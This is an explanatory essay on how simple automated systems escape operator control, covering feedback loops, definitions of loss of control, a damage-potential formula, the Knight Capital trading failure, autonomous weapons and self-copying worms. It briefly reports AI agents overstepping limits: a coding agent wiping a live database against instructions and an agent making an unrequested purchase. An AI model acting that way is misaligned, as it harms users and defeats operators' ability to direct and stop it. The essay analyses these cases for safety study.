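# How Simple Automated Systems Get Out of Control

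## What does it mean to lose control of a simple automated system?

Loss of control of an automated system means that the system no longer behaves as its operators intend and they cannot correct it in time to prevent harm. An operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and ought to be able to direct or stop it. Loss of control happens even in simple machines, and engineers were dealing with it long before the current generation of AI. Public discussion of the subject mostly concerns hypothetical machines that outthink people and pursue their own aims.

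Suppose someone sets a household thermostat, one of the simplest automated systems, to 18 degrees and leaves for a week. The temperature sensor then sticks at a low reading. The thermostat follows its rule and keeps the heating on, so the owner comes home to a stifling house and a large bill. The thermostat has no goals and doesn't resist being turned off, but the owner still loses control of it because they can't see the fault or reach the switch while they are away.

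*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses toasters and thermostats to introduce a study of weapons that choose their own targets. It divides control over an unsupervised system into two abilities. The first is predicting what the system will do in the place where it will run, including when it will fail, so that the operator uses it only where it will work. The second is correcting the system when it does something else. The owner of the thermostat had neither ability, though having one can partly make up for lacking the other. A toaster needs little watching because everyone knows what it does, and an erratic machine may be tolerable if someone stands next to it, ready to unplug it.

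People can fail to predict what a system will do even when they know its surroundings well. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighter jets, on their first deployment to the Pacific, suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the International Date Line, and that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had missed how the software would respond to it.

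How well an operator can correct a system depends on the person's role while it runs. With a human in the loop, the machine completes a step and then waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless the person watching interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or interrupt its actions while it runs. The owner of the thermostat in the empty house is out of the loop, but Scharre notes that the owner would be on the loop if they could check and reset it from a phone. He adds that these labels can overstate how much control a person has. A person with too little information to judge a request approves it only as a formality, and a passenger who may grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has only an illusion of control.

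Correction time matters most in practice. It is the time from the start of a failure to effective intervention, including the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. For the thermostat, it was up to a week, nearly all of which passed before anyone noticed the failure. A longer correction time increases the damage potential, which is the harm a failing system can do before an operator corrects it or it stops by itself.

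### Autonomy, complexity and intelligence

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving or watching each step. Scharre stresses that a system's complexity is independent of both its task and the human's place in the loop. People still tend to assume that autonomy rises with intelligence, and the assumption is reinforced by ordinary vocabulary, which classifies machines by sophistication rather than supervision. Scharre describes a loose scale of such words: "automatic" for toasters, mines and old mechanical thermostats, "automated" for programmable thermostats and self-driving cars, "autonomous" for systems that learn, and "intelligent" for machines such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

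A system can be autonomous and dangerous without any intelligence. A land mine responds to a single threshold, and once someone has buried it, nobody approves or watches what it does. It is far more autonomous and far more dangerous than Deep Blue, which played chess better than almost anyone alive but could only choose chess moves.

The three properties affect control in different ways. Autonomy lengthens the time it takes to correct a system. Complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict, partly because larger programs contain more errors. Scharre cites estimates that industry software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Space shuttle engineers did reach zero errors, but in only about 500,000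 lines of code, and Scharre considers the labour this took unfeasible for larger systems. Intelligence lets a system handle more situations, but also makes it harder for operators to tell which situations it can't handle.

"Comparatively simple" systems therefore span a wide range. The simplest follow fixed rules, such as a thermostat or a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help). A worm's code accounts for all of its behaviour, so nobody needs to attribute motives to it.

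Narrow learned systems do one job, such as recognising objects in photographs, and learn it from examples instead of written rules. Their mistakes can be hard to foresee. Scharre describes work by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image classifiers that generally matched people at the task identified pictures of static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre is less troubled by the error rate than by how alien the errors are, because operators cannot plan around mistakes they are unable to imagine.

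AI agents are at the upper end. They are AI models connected to tools that take a series of actions towards a task. How much an agent can affect depends heavily on its permissions, which set what it may read, change, run or spend. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research describe two cases. A coding agent wiped an entire live database although its user had told it to change nothing. An OpenAI agent, asked only to find the cheapest option, made the purchase, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible. These systems are much more capable than a thermostat but well short of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

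### Control as a feedback loop

Engineers picture control as a loop with four stages. A sensor observes the state of a process, a controller decides what to do and issues a command, an actuator carries out the command, and the process responds. The sensor's next observation picks up that response. A person can also do the observing and deciding.

The thermostat example has two such circuits. In the inner one, the thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler. In the outer one, the owner checks the thermostat and adjusts it. A stuck sensor broke the inner circuit, and the fault went uncorrected because the owner was away. Most of what follows about loss of control concerns the outer circuit, which includes the operator.

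Safety engineers have built on this idea with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as the result of a control structure that failed to keep a system within safe limits. Engineers using older techniques look for the part that broke, but under STAMP there may be no such part, because components that each work as designed can still produce a loss in combination. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding weaknesses in the control structure before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to systems that contain AI.

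An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and through which signals. Next, the analyst asks how each command could become unsafe, which can happen in four ways. The command "turn the heating off", for example, may never come, may come when the house needs heat and let the pipes freeze, may come too late, or may last for the wrong length of time. The analyst then works backwards from each of these to its possible causes.

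Those causes can lie anywhere in the loop. Observation fails when readings are missing, wrong or late. Decisions can go wrong because the operator misunderstands the system. Barrett and colleagues describe three forms of this mistake. Some people overrate an AI and rely on it for work beyond its ability. Others underrate it and build safeguards too weak to contain it. Still others once understood it accurately but didn't revise their view after conditions changed. An operator who understands the system can also decide badly. A company may not have set a limit at which it would intervene. It may see that a system should be switched off but leave it running because its revenue depends on it. Or it may drop a precaution after a year without incidents, wrongly concluding that the system is safe when it was only lucky.

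Even a correct decision has to reach the system and take effect. A kill switch, which lets someone order a system to stop, is useless if the order gets lost on the network, arrives too late or fails an identity check. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically once a measurement passes a set limit, so no human has to notice the problem or decide to act. It depends instead on the sensor and on whoever chose what to measure and what limit to set.

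Barrett and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that control structures decay. Organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and operators' knowledge becomes outdated as the process changes. These weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several of them at once. Leveson criticises many accident investigations for addressing that event but not the decay.

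Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. They did not compare it with rival approaches, they studied only one simple arrangement in which people control a process containing AI, and their worked example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical. Some scenarios in their catalogue, in which an AI has its own goals and ignores commands that conflict with them, have little bearing on thermostats or worms. But a good part of the catalogue consists of failures of sensing, understanding, willingness and timing, which can happen even when the machine has no goals.

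### Too fast to interrupt

One entry in that catalogue is a controller that is slower than the process it controls. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had made this point decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene in the machines they make. Even machines that do not exceed human intelligence in any way act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks. People may work out what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before managing to stop.

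Wiener's reasoning depends on the same feedback loop. He wrote that a person who can stop a machine also needs information that shows when to stop it. He compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient cannot stand because no signal indicates where the limbs are. In the old fable, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the apprentice had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

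Wiener's most useful example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not need to run quickly for this to happen, only faster than news about sales reaches its owner. Wiener noted that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together. He concluded that if people cannot intervene before the action is complete, they had better be certain that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want.

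Wiener's second argument was about originality. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he took this as proof that they escaped their maker's complete control. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. The general press also covered the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reprints a 1960 newspaper page reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat. In the abstract of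 his later article *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) still called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel was right that the machines of his day had no will, and his description still fits a worm or a thermostat. But it does not answer the argument about speed, because knowing where a machine's instructions came from gives an operator no extra time to stop it. The bottle factory does precisely what its owner put in, and presumably the software of the F-22s did too, but what someone "put in" includes every consequence they failed to foresee. Samuel's dictum is also less accurate for learned systems. The makers of an image classifier put in examples and a training procedure, but no programmer wrote a rule that turns wavy lines into animals.

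### The dispute over the term

Writers on AI policy now use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. Scharre uses it most broadly, counting any failure of an autonomous system as a loss of effective control because the system has stopped behaving as the operator intends. This definition includes a toaster burning toast, so he needs damage potential as a separate measure to tell trivial cases from serious ones.

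The strictest widely cited definition comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where control could be regained, but only at extreme cost. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it uncertain whether such cases counted.

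Bengio and colleagues cover today's reliability failures in a separate chapter. Their loss-of-control scenarios require a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They also leave aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that oversight withers. A worm that nobody can recall from the internet might be hard enough to bring back under control, but it would still fall outside their definition because it is not a general-purpose AI. This boundary is reasonable for assessing risks at the frontier of AI, but it separates events that have causes in common. Bengio and colleagues say the danger of a setting depends on the importance of the systems an AI touches, its access and its permissions, and these matter just as much for a crude program.

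In a scheme from Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, and they do not count it as loss of control. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a United States government threshold for national-level events. Under this scheme, the wiped database and the unrequested purchase are both deviations.

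They support the lower line with a literature review. In 130 works they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight fell in the bounded category, four in the strict one, and none below the line. They infer that researchers do not use the term for small events. That inference is weak because they chose the works for their interest in the implications of future AI progress, so small present-day mishaps were unlikely to appear. They also used a single cost estimate for both axes, so the review cannot show cases where severity and persistence differ. Their own survey of other industries is also evidence against the inference, since road-safety regulators apply the term to a car that swings off its driver's intended path, and aviation authorities apply it to an aircraft that leaves its flight path.

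Their better argument is the practical worry that officials will stop listening if every misfire is called a loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, already covers the wiped database. Stix and colleagues think its drafters meant something larger, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market. A 2025 United States Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope.

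Two other definitions depend on what the operator or overseer can still do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. It compares this with accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems exceeded their operators' ability to intervene.

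| Definition | What has to happen | Small failure, quickly reversed | Runaway program that is not general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | An autonomous system stops behaving as its operator intends | Counts | Counts |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system breaks its instructions, rules or limits | Counts on a literal reading | Depends on what qualifies as AI |
| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Disputed | Does not count |
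| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Does not count | Depends on what qualifies as AI |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic results | Unlikely to count | Does not count |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm from an AI system passes about $1.4 billion | "Deviation" only | Depends on what qualifies as AI |
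| Bengio and colleagues | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Does not count | Does not count |

For simple systems, the most workable test is whether the operator could step in before the harm was done. Burnt toast that someone rescues when it starts to smoke doesn't count as a loss of control, but the wiped database does, because the operator easily regained control only after the data was gone. The test applies equally to programs without AI. It sets no minimum for scale or permanence, so a loss of control may be trivial or ruinous. Stix and colleagues allow for a ruinous loss of control without any hostile aim, naming "pure malfunctions" as a possible trigger alongside AI systems whose goals conflict with their makers' intentions.

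## How much damage can a system do before someone stops it?

A failing system keeps doing harm until someone stops it or it runs out of what it needs to continue. One of the simplest examples is a faulty machine gun, which Scharre uses in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, to explain what could go wrong with a weapon that picks its own targets. A machine gun normally fires until the gunner releases the trigger, which lets a small metal part called the sear spring into place and block the mechanism. If the sear is too worn to catch, the gun keeps firing after the gunner lets go. Soldiers call this a runaway gun. The only way to stop it is to break the ammunition belt, and the gunner has to keep the barrel pointed somewhere safe until that is done.

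Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was on patrol in Afghanistan when he heard that a light machine gun had started firing uncontrollably at his own outpost. A soldier had tried to take it apart without unloading it, and the sear came out with the pistol grip. Bullets flew across the outpost until someone broke the ammunition belt, but nobody died. In South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun went out of control on a firing range, swivelled towards a neighbouring gun position and killed nine soldiers, although an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Some press reports blamed a rampaging robot, but Scharre's sources thought a mechanical fault and bad luck were more likely.

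### A formula for damage potential

Scharre's 2016 study of operational risk lists the factors that determine how much damage a system can do. One is inherent hazard, the harm that could result if the system performs its task wrongly, which depends on the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track, and a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser. The other factors are how fast the system acts, how long it takes to correct, how much ammunition it has and how large an area it can reach. Scharre adds that militaries must count how many identical systems are running at once, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

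He doesn't combine these factors into an equation, but for a system that does harm at a constant rate they fit a simple one:

damage = copies × min [ rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act), cap ]

"Min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets. The rate is the harm from each action multiplied by the number of actions per minute. The cap is the most harm one copy can do with the ammunition, money or other resources available to it. Reach affects both the rate and the cap, because a system can only damage what it can get to, and a wider search may find more targets.

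Faster supervision reduces the damage only if someone can step in before the system would stop by itself. Suppose a runaway gun fires ten rounds a second from a belt of 200, which runs out after 20 seconds. A soldier who needs five seconds to notice, decide and break the belt limits the damage to 50 rounds. A soldier who needs a minute makes no difference. Cutting that soldier's response time to 30 seconds wouldn't help either, but a belt of 100 rounds would halve the damage.

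The number of copies matters because machines of the same type can all make the same mistake. People's mistakes tend to differ, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would all make exactly the same one. If the copies draw on one shared pool, such as a company's bank account, the cap applies to their combined damage, not to each copy separately.

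The formula is a simplification, and it fails most obviously when the rate changes. A program that copies itself can cause exponentially growing damage, so a short delay adds far more damage late in the failure than at the start. The formula also helps little when a single action does all the harm, as with the coding agent that wiped a database, because correction time then hardly matters. A system may also do harm without acting at all. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with pointing out that an armed machine that ignores commands can disrupt a military operation without firing, much as a minefield does.

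### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The formula is easier to test on a trading firm, where the damage is measured in dollars. Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares. The official account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

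The trouble arose in SMARS, a program that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. Knight had written new SMARS code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The firm intended this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg.

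Power Peg was no longer safe to run. It had originally relied on a counter of completed trades to stop when a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

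The first warnings were automated emails that an internal system began sending to Knight's staff at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, its staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled and kept sending out child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

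When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. They couldn't tell from this what had gone wrong, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display each account's limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports that morning. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

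One attempted repair made the problem worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so incoming orders now triggered it there too, which increased the number of failing copies in the formula.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it owed shares it would have to buy back. It ultimately lost more than $460 million on these positions.

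### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. It lost only about $115 on the average trade, but SMARS was making nearly 1,500 trades a second. If the losses had built up at a constant rate, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. Acting on the emails before the market opened might have prevented the loss entirely.

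A hard limit could have stopped SMARS faster than any person. The account involved had a $2 million limit on its total positions, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The estimates below assume that the positions grew steadily and that Knight would have lost about 7 per cent of their value no matter when SMARS was stopped.

| When the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
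|---|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| After 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| At a $100 million position limit, after about 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| At the existing $2 million limit, in under a second | $2 million | $140,000 |

These figures are approximate because the order gives no minute-by-minute account of the losses. The $10 million a minute is an average based on the $460 million Knight eventually lost on the positions. The rate probably rose during the failure, because the botched repair spread the fault to more servers and Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. If the losses started more slowly, a five-minute stop would have saved even more than estimated. A position limit would probably have let through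 somewhat more than its nominal amount, because Knight's limits ignored orders it had sent but exchanges had not yet filled.

A limit this tight could also interrupt legitimate business, and the order does not show how often normal trading in that account came close to $2 million. But even the looser limit in the table, 50 times as high, would have prevented about 98 per cent of the loss. It would have worked without anyone understanding Power Peg, the task that took up most of the 45 minutes.

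Knight had received a warning less than a year earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and generated automated price quotes from it when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 failure, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

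### One targeting error in four weapons

Knight's limits failed because nothing enforced them while SMARS was running. Designers can also build limits into a system, so that it stays fairly safe even when nobody can call it back. Scharre's 2016 study illustrates this with four weapons for attacking enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical at the time. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, and Scharre supposes that this software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

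The first weapon is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals. Nobody can recall it after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes, and the operator has to fire it at a known or likely target. An error causes damage only if a wrong target is in the missile's view during the flight. An operator who learns of a mistake can stop firing them.

The Israeli Harpy drone can fly for more than two and a half hours while it searches a wide area for radars. When it finds one, it crashes into it. Its operators need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. They can stop launching Harpies after a mistake, but may be unable to recall those already in flight.

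Scharre concludes that the Harpy has greater damage potential than the HARM, even with a warhead of the same size. A single Harpy is more likely to find a wrong target, and there are more wrong targets it could hit, but each weapon can hit at most one. The difference is larger when operators launch many. If they launch 20 Harpies before anyone discovers the first mistake, it may already be too late to recall the other 19.

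The third weapon is a reusable drone that searches as widely as a Harpy but radios each target to a human controller and waits for approval before firing a missile. The controller may still approve a wrong target, but can then correct for the fault or halt the attacks, so one error need not lead to another.

The last is a similar drone that needs no approval. It could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and Scharre suggests it might stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles. Like the Harpy, it could take a long time to correct, but the maximum damage is much higher. Even if both drones carried the same missiles and made the same identification error, the approval step would limit the damage from the drone that needs it to roughly one missile at a time.

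Being able to reuse a weapon also changes how often people use it. In *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk about the book of the same name, Scharre (2018) described an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy had in the 1980s. It could fly over the horizon and search for Soviet ships by itself, but the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told him it had been hard to say when to use it. Each ship carried only a few, they were expensive, and firing one without knowing where the enemy was might waste it. A drone that finds nothing can fly home, so commanders have less reason not to launch it.

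Commanders could also send a fully autonomous drone on patrol before any fighting had begun. Whoever launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, but a fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis might attack without anyone having made that decision. It could attack a genuine enemy radar, exactly as programmed, when its commanders wanted no attack. The formula would badly understate the damage in that case, because the harm from starting a war depends little on how many missiles the drone carries.

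### Rare failures can still be costly

Damage potential does not include how likely a failure is. Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that machines should take over wherever they make fewer mistakes than people, an argument that *Army of None* calls a red herring. Scharre is happy to automate the tasks that machines do better, but wants a person to remain able to intervene, as a pilot can when an aircraft is on autopilot.

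A machine that fails rarely enough could do less harm overall than people who fail often, even if each of its failures is larger. But a failure rate that sounds low may not be low enough. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. In a campaign with millions of encounters, it could do so hundreds of times. An army might withstand a hundred mistakes spread over a year but not a hundred in one afternoon, and identical machines are more likely to make their mistakes close together.

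Keeping a person available to intervene avoids much of this dilemma, but it may not be possible underwater or where an enemy is jamming communications. Militaries have the most reason to want full autonomy in those conditions. Scharre thinks the military need would have to be very strong to justify the risk.

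## Why can self-copying programs escape their authors?

The longer an operator takes to stop a self-copying program, the more copies there are to stop. In the damage formula, the number of copies stayed fixed unless someone changed it, as Knight's staff did by mistake, but a worm increases that number by itself. Most of its copies also run on other people's computers, so the author soon has no list of the infected machines and no way to switch them off.

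### How fast copies multiply

Suppose a worm tries internet addresses at random and copies itself to any vulnerable computer it finds. At first nearly every vulnerable computer is still clean, and the number of infected ones doubles at regular intervals. Later, more and more attempts land on computers that already have the worm, so growth slows and finally stops. The logistic equation describes this pattern:

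dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

Here t is the time since release, N is the number of infected computers at that time, and dN/dt is the speed at which N is rising. K is the total number of vulnerable computers. The growth rate, r, is the number of new infections that each infected computer causes per second while almost all the others are clean. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers still uninfected, which falls from nearly 1 to 0. If the outbreak starts with N₀ infected computers, the solution is:

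N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−rt))

where e is the constant 2.718. In the early phase the number of infections doubles every 0.693/r seconds, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2.

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, shows how short that time can be. It began spreading on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft database software. In their first analysis, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second, and that the worm reached at least 75,000 computers. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds makes r about 0.0815 per second, so each infected computer infected another roughly every 12 seconds. With K at 75,000 and a single infected computer at the start, the equation gives these numbers:

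| Time since release | Infected computers, according to the equation |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 54,900 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 |

Someone who halted the whole outbreak after one minute would have had 133 computers to clean. After two minutes, they would have had more than 100 times as many. According to the equation, 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers would have been infected after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. If the doubling time is off by a second either way, that time could be as short as 2 minutes 25 seconds or as long as 3 minutes 5 seconds.

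The real worm passed 90 per cent within its first 10 minutes. Nobody knows exactly when, partly because its author made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses. As a result, each copy tried only part of the internet, and many never reached the addresses that researchers were monitoring. A fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), reported that the worm infected at least 74,856 addresses in its first half hour.

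Researchers could measure the total number of attempts more reliably. It followed the logistic curve closely at first, then levelled out abruptly after about three minutes, at some 55 million attempts a second, because the worm had run out of network capacity. Early on, each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second on average. If 75,000 copies had kept that up, they would have made 300 million attempts a second, more than five times what the network carried. Once the network was full, new copies competed with old ones for the same connections and added little to the total. Capping the equation at 55 million attempts a second moves the 90 per cent mark to a little under five minutes. This correction is rough because congestion varied from site to site, but it fits the measurements better.

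Code Red, a worm of July 2001, had searched for victims in much the same way but waited for each address to reply before going on. The number of infected computers doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate, the equation gives about 13 hours for Code Red to reach 90 per cent of the 359,000 computers it infected, long enough for people to notice and respond. Slammer did not wait for replies, and it had infected almost every vulnerable computer long before the first network administrators began blocking its traffic, even though many reacted quickly, within an hour.

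The Slammer worm did its damage by flooding networks, although it carried no instructions to destroy anything. The flood led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. What a worm does once released doesn't depend on what its author intended. Authors can also lose control of worms they release as attacks, but the clearest cases are those in which the author wanted no damage at all.

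### The Xerox worm that crashed a building

Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre (PARC) built programs called worms to put idle computers to work at night. They took the name from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a network and nobody can kill it. The centre had more than 100 computers on one local network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as a set of segments, each running on a different computer. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle computer and copied the program onto it, which restored the worm to its intended size.

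The engineers were careful to run their worms only on computers that reported being idle. They also gave the worms no software for writing to a local disk, so the worms could not damage anyone's files there. Some worms did useful or playful jobs, such as showing a cartoon of the day on screens around the building or telephoning people with wake-up calls.

One night the engineers left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm took it over within moments and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp never found the cause, but suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted in transit and crashed every computer it was loaded onto. The surviving segments were still one short, so they moved on to the next idle computer and crashed that too. The rule of replacing missing segments was sound, but as with the thermostat with the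 stuck sensor, following it could not correct the shortage, so the worm kept repeating the same action.

Nobody could tell which computers were still running healthy segments, and some were in locked rooms. The engineers had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a command over the network for every running segment to halt, whatever it was doing. The worm stopped immediately, leaving about 100 dead computers around the building for people to restart.

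The engineers also found that a worm could grow even when its code was intact. If someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, a worm with one segment at each end lost contact between the two. Each segment then correctly followed its program, treating the other as failed and starting a replacement. Once the cable was reconnected, the network had four segments instead of the intended two.

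The researchers responded by making the segments exchange and check more information. A segment that kept failing to receive reports would shut down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They also wrote a separate safety program, the "worm watcher", that could shrink an overgrown worm or stop it. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

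The emergency stop worked under favourable conditions. Xerox owned all the computers, the network was still carrying messages, and every running segment accepted the command. The person who wrote the next famous worm had none of these advantages.

### The Morris worm and the one-in-seven rule

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then mainly linked universities, laboratories and military sites. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show that network security was poor. He intended the worm to spread widely but go unnoticed, using too little computing time to disturb anyone's work.

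Robert Morris tried to keep copies of his worm from piling up on the same computer by making it check for an existing copy before installing itself. But he feared that programmers would defend their computers by making them falsely report that they already had a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. As a further limit, a copy stopped running whenever someone shut down its computer, which typically happened every week or two.

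Whether this was enough depended on how often copies tried to infect a computer that already had the worm. At one attempt a day, the computer would gain an average of one extra copy a week, which the next shutdown would clear. At one attempt a minute, it would gain more than eight an hour, or about 200 a day. The court found that Morris had underestimated how often these attempts would happen.

The number of attempts also grows, because every extra copy makes its own. Suppose the worm has already reached every vulnerable computer, with one copy on each, and every copy tries to infect another computer seven times an hour. On average, one of the seven attempts succeeds, so the number of copies at least doubles every hour. The average computer would have at least 64 copies after six hours and more than 1,000 after ten, if it could still run them.

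Blocking six attempts in seven therefore made the growth seven times slower but left it exponential. With weekly shutdowns, the average computer would have stayed below two copies only if each copy made no more than about five attempts a week. Morris weakened the worm's only limit on copying because an absolute ban on second copies, though it would have prevented the pile-up, would also have given defenders a simple way to protect their computers.

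The court's description simplifies the program slightly. *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, describes the program based on a reconstruction of its code. A new copy started running first and looked for other copies afterwards. When two copies found each other, a random draw decided which should quit. One new copy in seven skipped this step and became "immortal". On average, this left as many permanent extra copies as in the court's version, but the copies that lost the draw also added to the load because they could keep working for a long time before quitting. New copies also had no record of which computers their predecessors had infected, so they kept trying to reinfect the computers they had come from.

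*The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) adds that timing errors made the worm worse at limiting itself as infections increased, and that a single computer could end up running a hundred or more copies.

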